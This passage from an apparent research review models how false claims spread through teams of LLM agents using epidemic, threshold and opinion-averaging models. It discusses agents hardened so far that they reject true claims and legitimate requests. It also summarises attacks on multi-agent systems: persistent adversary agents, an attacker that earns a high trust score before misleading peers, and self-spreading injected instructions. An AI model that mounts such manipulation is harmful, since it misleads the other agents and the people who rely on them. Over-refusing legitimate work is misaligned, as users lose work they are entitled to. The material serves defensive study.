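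In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open models on 1,611 fact-checked false claims about politics, health and science. They labelled each claim as false and paired it with a correction. These examples made up 5% of the training material, and the rest was ordinary questions and answers. After fine-tuning, the models rejected an average of 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%.

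Some of this resistance carried over to unfamiliar subjects. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84% of new health claims, 69% of scientific ones and 62% of political ones. Training on a larger share of false claims had diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5% to 20% for Mistral-7B increased rejection from 79% to 85%, but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 57.9% to 55.2%.

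Raza and colleagues did not report how often the trained models rejected true claims. They named excessive refusal as a risk and left it to later work. A stable exam score does little to rule out this risk, because a model can answer exam questions well and still reject a correct report from another agent.

Kanaan and colleagues measured this cost. They fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the right action, then tested them on 204 real attacks drawn from fact-checking archives and scam text messages. When the models rated credibility before acting, Llama-3.1-8B went from acting on 78% of the attacks before training to 27% after, and still carried out 97% of genuine requests. Gemma-2-9B improved more, from 87% to 16%, but it went from carrying out 98% of genuine requests to 84%.

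Without the rating step, the trained Llama model still acted on 71% of the attacks, and the results varied widely between training runs. Training on genuine notices alone made Llama more vulnerable, and it acted on 97% of attacks even with the rating step. Fine-tuning an agent to do its job may therefore make it easier to mislead unless the training also includes requests it should refuse.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting good corrections, and models trained only to accept it became easier to mislead. Only the models trained on a mix of both improved consistently at both.

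### When hardening works only part of the time

An *e* of 0.6 can describe either an all-or-nothing vaccine or a leaky one. *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model* defines an all-or-nothing vaccine as one that gives full immunity to a share of recipients and none to the rest. A leaky vaccine partially protects every recipient, so each exposure is less likely to cause an infection. A project file that states the right version may fully protect the agents that read it and do nothing for the rest, while a general warning is closer to a leaky vaccine.

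When agents mix at random, both kinds of protection have the same effect on R. Hardening a share *h* of the agents lowers it to R(1 − *eh*), which is below 1 when

*h* > (1 − 1/R)/*e*

*Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* applies the same formula to a vaccine that is 95% effective. If agents have an R of 1.8 and an *e* of 0.6, the developer must harden 74% of them. If *e* is below 0.44, even hardening every agent won't bring R below 1.

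When agents meet the same claim repeatedly, all-or-nothing hardening protects them better on average than leaky hardening of the same strength. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of adopting a claim at each exposure, and leaky hardening with an *e* of 0.6 lowers this to 12%. After ten independent exposures, the probability of having adopted the claim is 97% for an unhardened agent and 72% for a hardened one. All-or-nothing hardening with the same *e* would lower the average probability to 39%, because 60% of the agents could never adopt the claim. In simulated epidemics with an R between 1 and 3, *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* likewise found that all-or-nothing vaccines reduced the size of the epidemic more than leaky ones in every scenario.

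Repeated exposure may erode an agent's protection less than this calculation implies. A model that rejects a sentence once may well reject it again. If so, its exposures aren't independent, and a warning protects it more like an all-or-nothing vaccine.

The coverage formula doesn't apply to the ten-agent star. There, *e* must exceed 0.69 if the developer hardens only the supervisor, or 0.44 if the developer hardens all ten agents. The first threshold is higher because a claim needs two adoptions to get back to the supervisor, and hardening the supervisor makes only one of them less likely. Of the five models that Kanaan and colleagues warned, only Gemini-3.6-Flash exceeded either threshold.

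Whether protection is leaky or all-or-nothing also matters more when a team has a single hub. At an *e* of 0.6, leaky protection for the supervisor gives every such team an R of 1.14. All-or-nothing protection gives 60% of teams an R of 0 and leaves the others at 1.8, so a developer with many teams would need to find out which supervisors were still unprotected.

### True claims that hardened agents reject

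Most of what agents tell one another is presumably true, so even a small drop in their willingness to accept true claims can outweigh a large drop in errors. Suppose an agent receives 100 claims from its peers, of which 5 are false. Hardening cuts its adoption of false claims from 60% to 20% and of true claims from 95% to 85%:

| | Before hardening | After hardening | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims adopted, out of 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 errors avoided |
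| True claims adopted, out of 95 | 90.25 | 80.75 | 9.5 truths lost |

The hardening has an *e* of 0.67, but it is worthwhile only if an error does nearly five times as much harm as a missed truth. That may be so if the error deletes a database and the missed truth only makes the agent check a file again. If a fifth of all claims were false, the hardening would prevent 8 errors and make the agent miss 8 more truths.

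The method made a large difference in Kanaan and colleagues' results. If 5 of 100 notices were false, the warning to Gemini-3.6-Flash would prevent about 1 harmful action but also about 39 legitimate ones. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B would prevent about 2.5 harmful actions and fewer than 1 legitimate one, provided that the model always rated credibility first.

A model can become more sceptical by getting better at telling false claims from true ones, or by accepting fewer claims, whether true or false. In another of their experiments, Kanaan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate machine-written stories and official information. Showing it examples of misleading text beforehand made its ratings of both stricter but hardly changed its ability to tell them apart. An unrelated message had much the same effect. Checking claims against good independent evidence avoids this problem because true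 claims pass the check.

Rejecting true claims does the most damage at a hub. If the supervisor in the software team rejects a true report from one worker, the other eight workers never see it, whereas a worker that rejects a true instruction is the only one to go without it.

The supervisor also passes on corrections. Suppose agents drop the wrong pandas version only when a peer tells them the right one, and a warning makes them ignore false claims and corrections equally often. β and δ then fall by the same proportion, so R = βρ/δ does not change. The claim spreads more slowly, but agents keep it for longer. Before hardening a supervisor, a developer should test how readily it accepts a correct report that contradicts something it has already written.

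Experiments differ on whether true claims need this help. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), one agent gave false testimony and another gave true testimony. Of the agents that held only the true evidence after the first round, 83% had received the false evidence by the second, while only 38% of those that held the false evidence had received the true evidence. Among agents that held both, fewer than 45% voted for the truth. The false testimony came from the agent in the key role, which may explain part of its advantage.

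*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* found the opposite on a set of common-sense questions. One correctly informed agent out of three gave the group 48–81% of the benefit of informing all three, while one misinformed agent caused only 25–28% of the harm of misinforming all three. In such a group, hardening that leads the others to ignore the informed agent would lose most of the benefit.

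### Enough links to check answers, few enough to contain errors

Removing links also blocks true claims. Niu and colleagues calculate when a network can have enough links for agents to check their answers but too few for errors to multiply. They assume that each agent forms its own answer, receives one from every peer it is linked to, and goes with the majority. If each answer is right 65% of the time, an agent needs answers from 16 peers, in addition to its own, to be right at least 90% of the time.

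This sets a minimum for R. In a network with two-way links, the spectral radius can't be lower than the smallest number of links that any agent has. If every agent has at least 16 links, R is at least 16*q*τ, where *q* is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim and τ is the total exposure per link. Niu and colleagues take a network of 32 agents, with τ set at 0.12, and try three values of *q*:

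| Chance of adoption, *q* | R with 16 links per agent | Links per agent that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | none |

The last two columns assume that all agents have the same number of links, which gives the lowest possible R for a given minimum number of links per agent. In the bottom row, no network of any shape meets both requirements, because an agent needs at least 16 links to be right at least 90% of the time, and errors multiply when every agent has 16 or more.

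Hardening can restore the range of suitable networks if it brings *q* below 0.52, which requires an *e* of only 0.22. But the agents must keep listening to correct answers. If they ignore a quarter of all messages, right or wrong, *q* falls by a quarter, but each agent needs about a third more links to receive enough answers. These effects roughly cancel, so there is still no suitable network.

The figure of 16 links depends on agents making mistakes independently, but copies of the same model may well make the same ones. Suppose that on 30% of questions all the agents give the same answer, which is right 65% of the time. Even if the majority were right on every other question, accuracy would be only 89.5%, so no number of links would reach the 90% target. The calculation also leaves out repeated discussion and weighting peers by trust. The conflict disappears if each sender divides a fixed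 amount of exposure among its readers, since extra links then don't raise R.

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off by experiment. Six GPT-3.5 agents answered MMLU questions in networks that ranged from a chain to one with every possible link. For 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, the researchers made one agent give a wrong answer. For another 500 that the group had answered wrongly, they gave one agent the right answer.

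Measured by how often such a change flipped the group's answer, errors had up to 19% less effect in the chain than in the fully linked network, while right answers had 10.5% more effect in the fully linked network than in the chain. The measure gives less weight to agents with many links, so it probably understates both differences. The group answered the most questions correctly in networks between these two extremes.

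The gain in accuracy was modest. In later tests with GPT-4o on six sets of problems, average accuracy was 84.5% in a chain, 82.2% in a fully linked network and 85.3% in a random one. These experiments can't confirm the limit that Niu and colleagues derived, because Shen and colleagues' networks contain no loops. R is therefore 0 in all of them, and the results show how errors travel in one direction. Niu and colleagues' own experiment with grok-4.3 gave no sign that an intermediate number of links was best.

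Shen and colleagues suggest giving many links to agents likely to be right and few to agents likely to be wrong. They trained a program that uses the agents' roles and the question's text to choose the links for each question. When they planted malicious instructions in one agent, accuracy fell by 1.24% in the networks the program chose and by as much as 11.8% in simple arrangements such as chains and trees.

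## Does one peer suffice to mislead an agent, or does it take several?

Most of the calculations so far treat every message from a misled peer as a separate attempt to convince the reader. If *n* peers assert a claim, the agent adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

With β = 0.3, this probability is 30% for one peer, 51% for two, 66% for three and 96% for nine. One peer can be enough, and each further peer adds less than the one before. Peers that state the truth don't change the result. That is reasonable for a virus, since healthy neighbours don't cancel out an infected one, but an agent can compare the messages it receives.

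### Agents that wait for agreement

Granovetter's *Threshold models of collective behavior* (1978) assumes instead that a person joins in only once enough others have. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2, the riot would stop at one person.

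*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) applies this idea to networks and expresses the threshold, φ, as a share of neighbours. An agent that reads *k* peers adopts the claim when *m* of them assert it and *m*/*k* ≥ φ. *Complex contagions and the weakness of long ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) covers the general case, complex contagion, in which adoption requires reinforcement from several sources. In simple contagion, exposures act independently.

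The choice of rule changes whom the developer of the ten-agent software team should protect. Suppose φ is 30%. One misled worker is one of the supervisor's nine sources, or 11%, so it can't mislead the supervisor however often it repeats the claim. A misled supervisor, however, misleads all nine workers at once, because it is each worker's only source. Under independent exposure, a misled worker would have a 30% chance of misleading the supervisor in every round.

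The supervisor then needs protection mainly against the documents and tools it uses itself. Three workers together could still mislead it, but they would seldom make the same mistake by chance. If each of the nine workers had an independent 5% chance of holding a particular false claim, at least three would hold it only 0.8% of the time. The danger is a faulty document that all nine read, because the supervisor would then receive nine reports that seem to confirm one another.

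Extra links can also protect agents under this rule. At a threshold of 30%, one peer can mislead only an agent that reads three peers or fewer. In a one-way chain, every agent reads a single peer, so a claim travels the whole chain. If all ten agents read one another, one or two misled agents convince no one else, but three convince the other seven in one round. Under independent exposure, the same links tripled R. Choosing agents by their number of links therefore works less well, because an agent is safer if it reads many peers but more dangerous if it is read by agents with few other sources.

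How far a claim spreads also depends on how the links are arranged. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) explains that links to distant parts of a network speed up simple contagion but may do little for complex contagion, because each delivers only one exposure. Suppose agents form a ring, each reads the two nearest agents on each side, and an agent adopts a claim when two of its four peers assert it. If two adjacent agents are misled, they convince the agents next to them, and the claim spreads around the whole ring. If the links ran between random agents instead, the two misled agents would seldom share a reader, and the claim would usually stop.

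### How one agent responds to a count of its peers

Experimenters can measure an agent's response directly by telling it how many peers accept a claim and recording what it does. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) did this with forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They told two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, that some of their ten peers had accepted the forecast and that the rest had not given an opinion.

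As more peers accepted a forecast, the probability that an agent adopted it followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first and then rising steeply, as a threshold model predicts. The number of peers needed for the steep rise varied widely. Mistral-7B had an even chance of accepting a plausible forecast when about 2 peers did, a borderline one at about 5, and an implausible one at about 10. Qwen2.5-3B accepted a plausible forecast from 3 peers described as experts but needed more than 9 described as unreliable. It accepted even an implausible forecast from one peer when instructed to be credulous, but never accepted one when instructed to be highly sceptical.

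Banerjee and Moghaddas then linked 30 such agents and chose claims that could either spread or die out. With Qwen2.5-3B, the claim reached an average of 67% of agents in a clustered ring and 43% in a random network with the same number of links, as complex contagion predicts. But the standard instructions were to accept a claim if "enough trusted peers" did, so a model that follows them will show a threshold whether or not it would show one without them.

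Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested whether agents respond to the number of peers or to the proportion. They told a small Mistral model how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked whether it would share the post too. The model shared it at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

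When the model followed more accounts, it took a larger number of them, but a smaller fraction, to give it an even chance of sharing a post. It needed about 6 or 7 accounts out of 20, 9 to 15 out of 50, and 12 to 18 out of 152 to have shared the post. The content mattered most when the model followed few accounts. When one of three followed accounts had shared a post, the model shared a statement supporting gun ownership 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

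A developer who measures this response doesn't need to choose between the theories. Let *f*(*m*, *k*) be the chance that an agent shares the post when *m* of its *k* contacts have. In the simulations, an agent reconsidered whenever another contact shared the post, so the chance that it had done so by the time *m* contacts had was

1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*))(1 − *f*(2, *k*)) … (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*))

If *f* always equals β, this becomes 1 − (1 − β)ᵐ, so independent exposure is a special case. Using the measured values of *f*, Baumann and Starnini closely predicted how far posts spread among 1,000 simulated agents. When they averaged the responses and ignored the number of contacts, the prediction was off by 17 to 38 percentage points on networks with large hubs. In the software team, the response of a worker with one source would therefore be a poor predictor of the response of a supervisor with nine.

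Both experiments gave agents only a count, without arguments, and sharing a political opinion isn't the same as accepting a factual error. The results are most relevant to forums that display votes or shares.

### One persistent adversary or three

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while one or three adversaries kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked every honest agent the question in a separate call that its peers couldn't see. Across six models and three sets of questions, 0.6% of honest agents ended with the false answer when there was no adversary, 44.8% with one, and 60.5% with three.

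One adversary thus caused 74% as much infection as three. A strict threshold of 30% fails to explain this, since it predicts that one adversary among nine peers convinces nobody and three convince everyone. Independent exposure doesn't fit well either, because if one adversary misleads 44.8% of agents, three independent ones should mislead about 83%, and more if the misled agents also spread the claim.

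A more likely explanation is that some models accept a false claim from a single persistent adversary on some questions, while others resist three. Before the discussion, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85% of one set of questions correctly. After facing three adversaries, HY3 gave the false answer on 25% of the questions it had answered correctly, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80%. About four fifths of the eventual infection had occurred by round 4, although the adversaries continued for another 12 rounds. If each message had an independent chance of persuading an agent, the remaining agents would have kept accepting the false claims.

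One result does suggest reinforcement. With three adversaries, an honest agent's chance of switching to the false answer in a given round rose from 9% when no other honest agent held it to 66% when at least five did. But in the first round, when almost no honest agent held the false answer, at least 23% of each model's agents switched. The 9% figure is lower because it includes later rounds in groups where no honest agent had switched, and those groups probably had the most resistant models or the least convincing false answers. Some of the rise therefore comes from differences between groups, not from the influence of converted peers.

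The presence of other honest agents gave little protection on average. When Huang and colleagues paired one honest agent with one adversary, the honest agent ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for honest agents in the ten-agent group. The difference was not statistically significant, and its direction varied by model. GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer 83% of the time when paired with an adversary and 46% in the group, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did so 47% of the time in the pair and 71% in the group. These comparisons used only 30 questions per model.

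Honest peers can dilute a false claim only if they contradict it, and they often did not. Agents that privately gave the true answer rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their messages.

### Answers that agents give only in private

Agents that had accepted the false answer often kept quiet about it as well. With three adversaries, honest agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in only 19.7% of their messages. Agents whose private answer was false endorsed the claim in 34% of their messages, ignored it in 37%, hedged in 21% and rejected it in 7%.

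When Huang and colleagues asked agents for the answer they themselves believed, the agents repeated 86% of their false answers, so these private answers were not just summaries of the conversation. A language model labelled all the answers, which adds some error, but correcting for a second model's judgements lowered the final infection rate only from 60.5% to 57.8%.

An agent that believes a false claim without mentioning it doesn't expose its peers, so the claim spreads more slowly than one would predict from the agents' private answers. The agent can still do harm, like the worker that writes code for pandas 2 without mentioning the version. A developer who estimates adoption from the conversation alone would miss that agent.

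An agent's public statements may also affect its later answers. Among agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 1.8% of those that rejected the false claim gave the false answer after the round, compared with 27.8% of those that endorsed it. The agents that endorsed the claim may already have been wavering, so this doesn't prove that instructing agents to object would protect them.

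### Teams in which nobody means to deceive

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* covers the more ordinary case, in which agents have read a false passage but have not been told to defend it. The researchers gave the passage to none, one, two or all three members of a team. To separate the effect of discussion from that of the passage, they also took the majority answer from three copies of the model that did not talk to each other, with the same number reading the passage.

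With one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than this silent vote. On moral judgement questions, discussion was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the team voted afterwards, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded a peer that would otherwise have helped outvote it. With two or three misinformed agents, discussion improved accuracy over the silent vote by up to 24 points for GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, but helped Llama-3.3 on only some tasks.

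On the common-sense questions, one misinformed agent caused about a quarter of the harm that three did, compared with 74% in the experiment with adversaries. But the two experiments measured harm differently. One misinformed agent changes a three-way vote only if it convinces a second agent, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every agent that gave way. Their adversaries also repeated the claim for 16 rounds, while these teams usually voted after three rounds.

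Misinformed agents had more influence than uninformed ones because they disagreed with their peers more often, in 50–93% of pairs compared with 7–39%. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a peer, it was no more likely to adopt the peer's answer if that peer was misinformed. Speaking order also mattered. Peers that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer 24–62% of the time when it spoke last in each turn and at most 17% of the time when it spoke first. Neither independent exposure nor a simple threshold takes order into account.

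Discussion also rarely corrected the misinformed agents. In teams of five, 10–36% of agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Uninformed majorities won mostly by outvoting them.

### Averaging opinions with stubborn peers

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use a model in which an agent doesn't switch from resisting a claim to adopting it. Its opinion shifts by degrees, and peers that hold the truth pull it back. The model comes from the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen. Let *b*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* gives to the false claim in round *t*, and *s*ᵢ the probability it gave before hearing from anyone. Then

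*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = γᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢ*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − αᵢ)Σⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)]

Here γᵢ is the agent's attachment to its initial opinion, αᵢ is the weight it gives to its current opinion relative to its peers', and *w*ᵢⱼ is its trust in peer *j*. Each agent's trust weights add up to 1.

Suppose every agent in the software team starts at 0, with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, except for a stubborn supervisor that always holds the false claim at 1. Each worker reaches 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 after one round and 0.56 after two, and eventually settles at 0.67. If one worker is stubborn instead, and the supervisor trusts all nine workers equally, the supervisor settles at 0.12 and the other workers at 0.08. If agents state whichever of two answers they think more likely, one stubborn agent misleads the whole team when it is the supervisor but nobody when it is a worker. The 30% threshold gave the same result.

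The two models diverge when agents have no attachment to their initial opinions (γ = 0). In that case, one stubborn agent anywhere in a connected network eventually persuades everyone else. But in this team, a stubborn worker would need 23 rounds to move the supervisor's opinion past one half, and most tasks would be over by then.

Abedini and colleagues fitted the equation to discussions among agents built on six language models, which reported probabilities for each answer over ten rounds. The equation explained 85–98% of the variation in those probabilities. When fitted only to the first seven rounds, it explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three. However, opinions usually settled within ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round 7 might also have done well. The instructions also told agents how readily to change their minds, which may have made them behave more as the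 equation predicts.

The attacker's position provides stronger evidence. In teams of six, Abedini and colleagues measured the share of honest agents that an attacker moved from the right answer to a wrong one. The attacker moved 65% from the centre of a star, 33% when all agents read one another, and 24% from the edge of a star. Every honest agent read the attacker directly in both the first and second arrangements. If each exposure acted independently, adoption should therefore have been at least as high in the fully linked team, but it was only about half as high. A strict 30% threshold would have prevented all adoption in that team, because the attacker was one of five peers, or 20%. Averaging fits the results better than either independent exposure or a strict threshold.

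These honest peers gave more protection than those in Huang and colleagues' conversations, perhaps because every agent here had to state its answer and reasons each round.

### Adjusting how much agents trust one another

In the averaging model, lowering *w*ᵢⱼ reduces an attacker's influence without making agents more stubborn towards everyone else. Abedini and colleagues gave each agent ten warm-up questions with known answers and set its trust score to the square of its accuracy, so 80% correct gave a score of 0.64. They printed the score beside each of the agent's messages and told the agents reading them to rely on these scores when choosing an answer.

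An attacker can defeat this by answering the warm-up questions correctly, so the researchers also updated the scores on a random fifth of later questions. The table shows the share of honest agents that switched from the right answer to a wrong one, averaged over the three arrangements.

| Model | No scores | Warm-up scores | Warm-up scores, attacker earns trust first | Same attacker, scores updated later |
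|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Even with score updates, an attacker that had earned trust did more damage on three of the five models than an ordinary attacker did without scores.

Trust scores seem to have helped even agents with only one source, though in theory they shouldn't. A worker's weights must add up to 1, so the supervisor's weight is 1 however low its score. Yet GPT-5 mini agents averaged 2% over the three arrangements, so their figure with an attacker at the centre of a star must have been below 8%. An agent that sees a low score can apparently fall back on its own answer, which the equation doesn't allow for unless γ or α changes too.

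Trust scores work less well against honest mistakes by a reliable hub. A supervisor that is nearly always right earns a high score, which gives its workers more reason to follow it when it misreads a document. The jump from 9% to 95% for GPT-OSS-120B shows how far agents may follow a trusted peer that is wrong.

### An experiment to tell the rules apart

An independent-exposure model fits a pipeline best, because an agent with one source has no other messages to weigh. A threshold model suits agents that see a tally of their peers' answers, and an averaging model suits discussions in which everyone states an answer. None of the three is a good fit for free conversation, where the language model and the question seem to matter more than the number of adversaries.

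A direct test would give one agent scripted messages from its peers and vary how many assert the false claim, how many state the truth and how many say nothing about it. The predictions below use β = 0.3, a threshold of 30%, and the averaging example's γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5. They assume that silent peers do not influence an averaging agent.

| What the agent reads | Independent exposure | 30% threshold | Averaging, final weight on the claim |
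|---|---|---|---|
| One peer asserts the claim | 30% chance | Adopts | 0.67 |
| One asserts it, eight say nothing | 30% chance | Does not adopt | 0.67 |
| One asserts it, eight state the truth | 30% chance | Does not adopt | 0.07 |
| Three assert it, six state the truth | 66% chance | Adopts | 0.22 |

If eight silent peers protect the agent, it follows a threshold, but if they protect it only when they state the truth, it is averaging. Scripted messages also keep the researchers from mistaking errors the agents have in common for transmitted ones. The researchers would need to repeat the test on many questions and several models, and to record private answers as well as public ones.

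The developer of the software team could run this test on the supervisor. If one worker's false claim misleads the supervisor even when the other eight state the truth, the supervisor needs to check each report separately. If the supervisor follows a threshold, so that it is misled only when several workers make the same false claim, it would do better to check its documents and tools instead. If it averages the reports, the developer could have all nine workers report which pandas version they found, since a worker that reports nothing can't offset a false report.

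## What changes when a claim is reworded as it is passed on?

The calculations so far assume that a claim stays the same as it spreads, but agents rarely copy a message word for word. They summarise it, translate it, merge it with other reports, or work out what it implies for the next step. Each of these can produce a variant, an altered form of the claim that other agents may adopt more or less readily than the original.

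Suppose a worker in the software team writes, "The tutorial I found uses pandas 2, so the project may need it." The supervisor could change this claim in at least four ways:

- It drops the hedge: "The project needs pandas 2."
- It adds authority: "Confirmed requirement: pandas 2."
- It makes the claim vaguer: "Use a recent version of pandas."
- It turns the claim into an unstated premise by asking for code built on a function that only pandas 2 has.

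### Lost hedges and added authority

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, which was not told which sentence was the original, judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. On average, 30% to 49% of rewrites changed the level of certainty, depending on the model, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

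The researchers also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first rewrite. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 51% to 40%. With these instructions, increases in certainty no longer outnumbered decreases, but the models still paraphrased many individual sentences inaccurately.

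Some message formats have no place to record doubt. If the worker's report has a field for the pandas version, the worker enters "2" whether it is sure or guessing. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that the next agent treats a shaky decision as settled because it arrives in a tidy form. In their tests, every receiving model was less overconfident when the decision came with a signal of uncertainty.

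Authoritative wording can greatly affect whether agents adopt a claim, as it did when Xie and colleagues presented false claims as company policy. But the researchers wrote that wording themselves, so their results don't measure how often an honest agent adds such a phrase when summarising.

### Lost details

When rewording makes a claim vague, a later agent may fill in the missing details with different ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of an agent that writes "set the counter". The agent that reads this may choose the wrong counter or value, because language models sometimes invent details that a message leaves out.

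Agents can also lose the evidence that would expose a false claim. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), one agent played a game eight times with its full history, while a chain of eight agents played once each and passed on notes of up to 300 characters. The notes lost 19% to 48% of what a model gained from the full history. An agent that had not yet worked out the rule could not write it down, and later agents did not have the earlier observations that would have revealed it. The character limit was not the main obstacle, since the rule of one game fitted into 261 characters.

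Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tracked how facts were lost over as many as 100 rounds of translation out of English and back. One news report began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load wrote off a car worth £50,000. When the other language was Thai, the report had changed by the tenth round to a bus being fined $50,000, and by the hundredth to a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation. The figure of 50,000 stayed in the story, so it still looked precise long after the rest had changed. Translation through French lost facts much more slowly. Stricter instructions reduced the changes. The main experiments used two small models.

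The agents' instructions also affect how much a message changes in retelling. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment in which 15 agents had passed a message down a chain with little distortion. The original researchers had told the agents to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster.

### News rewritten by 21 personas

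In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested whether distortion depends on who does the rewriting. They had GPT-4o play 21 personas, including a young parent, a medical expert and a lifestyle influencer. Each persona rewrote ten true news articles 30 times in a row, working from its own previous version. After every rewrite, an auditor program counted how many of ten factual questions about the original article the new version still answered. The score for a chain is the average number of lost answers, from 0 to 10.

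The young parent lost the most answers, 5.5 on average. Religious leaders, lifestyle influencers and politically partisan personas also lost many, especially on subjects close to their concerns. A neutral news agency, an investigative journalist, and medical and technology experts each lost fewer than two. In the worst chains, losses rose sharply between about the fifth and ninth rewrites and then stayed high.

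Mixing the personas increased the loss. The average loss exceeded three answers in 85% of chains with randomly assigned personas, compared with 31% of chains with a single persona. One likely reason is that a mixed chain almost always includes a persona that drops a given fact, and the agents after it never see that fact. But in some mixed chains the number of lost answers fell from five to one or none. Either later agents guessed the missing facts correctly or the auditor scored inconsistently.

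Maurya and colleagues label an average loss of more than three answers "propaganda", which is misleading because the auditor counts an omitted fact the same as a reversed one. A persona that sensationalised the news lost only two to three answers on average, about half as many as the young-parent persona, which may have left more out. The instructions also asked for a slant, such as requiring the left-wing persona to highlight economic inequality. The results show how quickly a role can strip facts from a message, but a neutral supervisor would probably distort it less.

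These chains also provide little evidence about adoption, because every agent had to rewrite what it received and none could reject it. A distorted claim may spread less well than the original. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that instructions designed to spread themselves between agents weakened over successive hops as language models reworded them.

### Variants of copied posts

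The largest study of variants concerns people. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) traced thousands of texts that Facebook users copied into their own posts between 2009 and 2011, before the site had a share button for posts. Its main example began, "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", and asked readers to repost it. Users changed the text in 11% of copies. These changes accumulated, so copies further down a chain differed more from the original.

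Most changes seem to have made little difference to how often people copied a text. A model in which every copy is equally likely to produce another closely matched how popularity varied between versions. But variants with a phrase such as "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who care will" averaged 11 copies, compared with 7 overall. Variants that included stray text from Facebook's buttons were a quarter as popular as those without it.

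Some variants also reached new readers. Liberals were the main source of the original health care post, while conservatives spread versions that blamed the government. Similarly, a few agents with a different role or instructions may adopt a wording that most agents do not, and an average adoption probability would not show this.

Users who had posted one variant seldom posted another, so Adamic and colleagues say that exposure to one variant usually gives immunity to the others. Immunity here means only that a user is unlikely to post another variant. Users may see no need to repeat a point they have already made, but an agent that reports on the same project every round may well repeat a claim in new words.

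### A weak claim that turns into a strong one

In *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks*, Eletreby, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) analyse a model in which each variant has its own chance of spreading. An agent that adopts one variant may change it into another before passing it on. They call this change "mutation", but some work on agent failures uses that word for an agent's spontaneous first failure.

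Suppose each agent that has adopted a claim reaches two others. Agents adopt the original wording with probability 0.4, so its R is 0.8 if nobody changes it. They adopt a more confident variant with probability 0.7, which gives an R of 1.4. One new adopter in ten turns the original into the variant, and nobody turns the variant back. The next-generation matrix lists the average number of new adopters that each agent produces:

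| The agent asserts | New adopters asserting the original | New adopters asserting the variant |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| The variant | 0 | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 |

Because the variant never changes back, the eigenvalues are the two diagonal entries, 0.72 and 1.4. R is the larger, 1.4, so the claim can spread widely even though the original wording would die out.

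The original claim usually dies out before any agent adopts the reworded variant. Each agent asserting the original leads an average of 0.72 others to assert it, so one seed results in an average of 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.57, agents asserting the original, including the seed. Each of these agents produces an average of 0.08 adopters of the variant, so the original directly produces only about 0.29 adopters in total.

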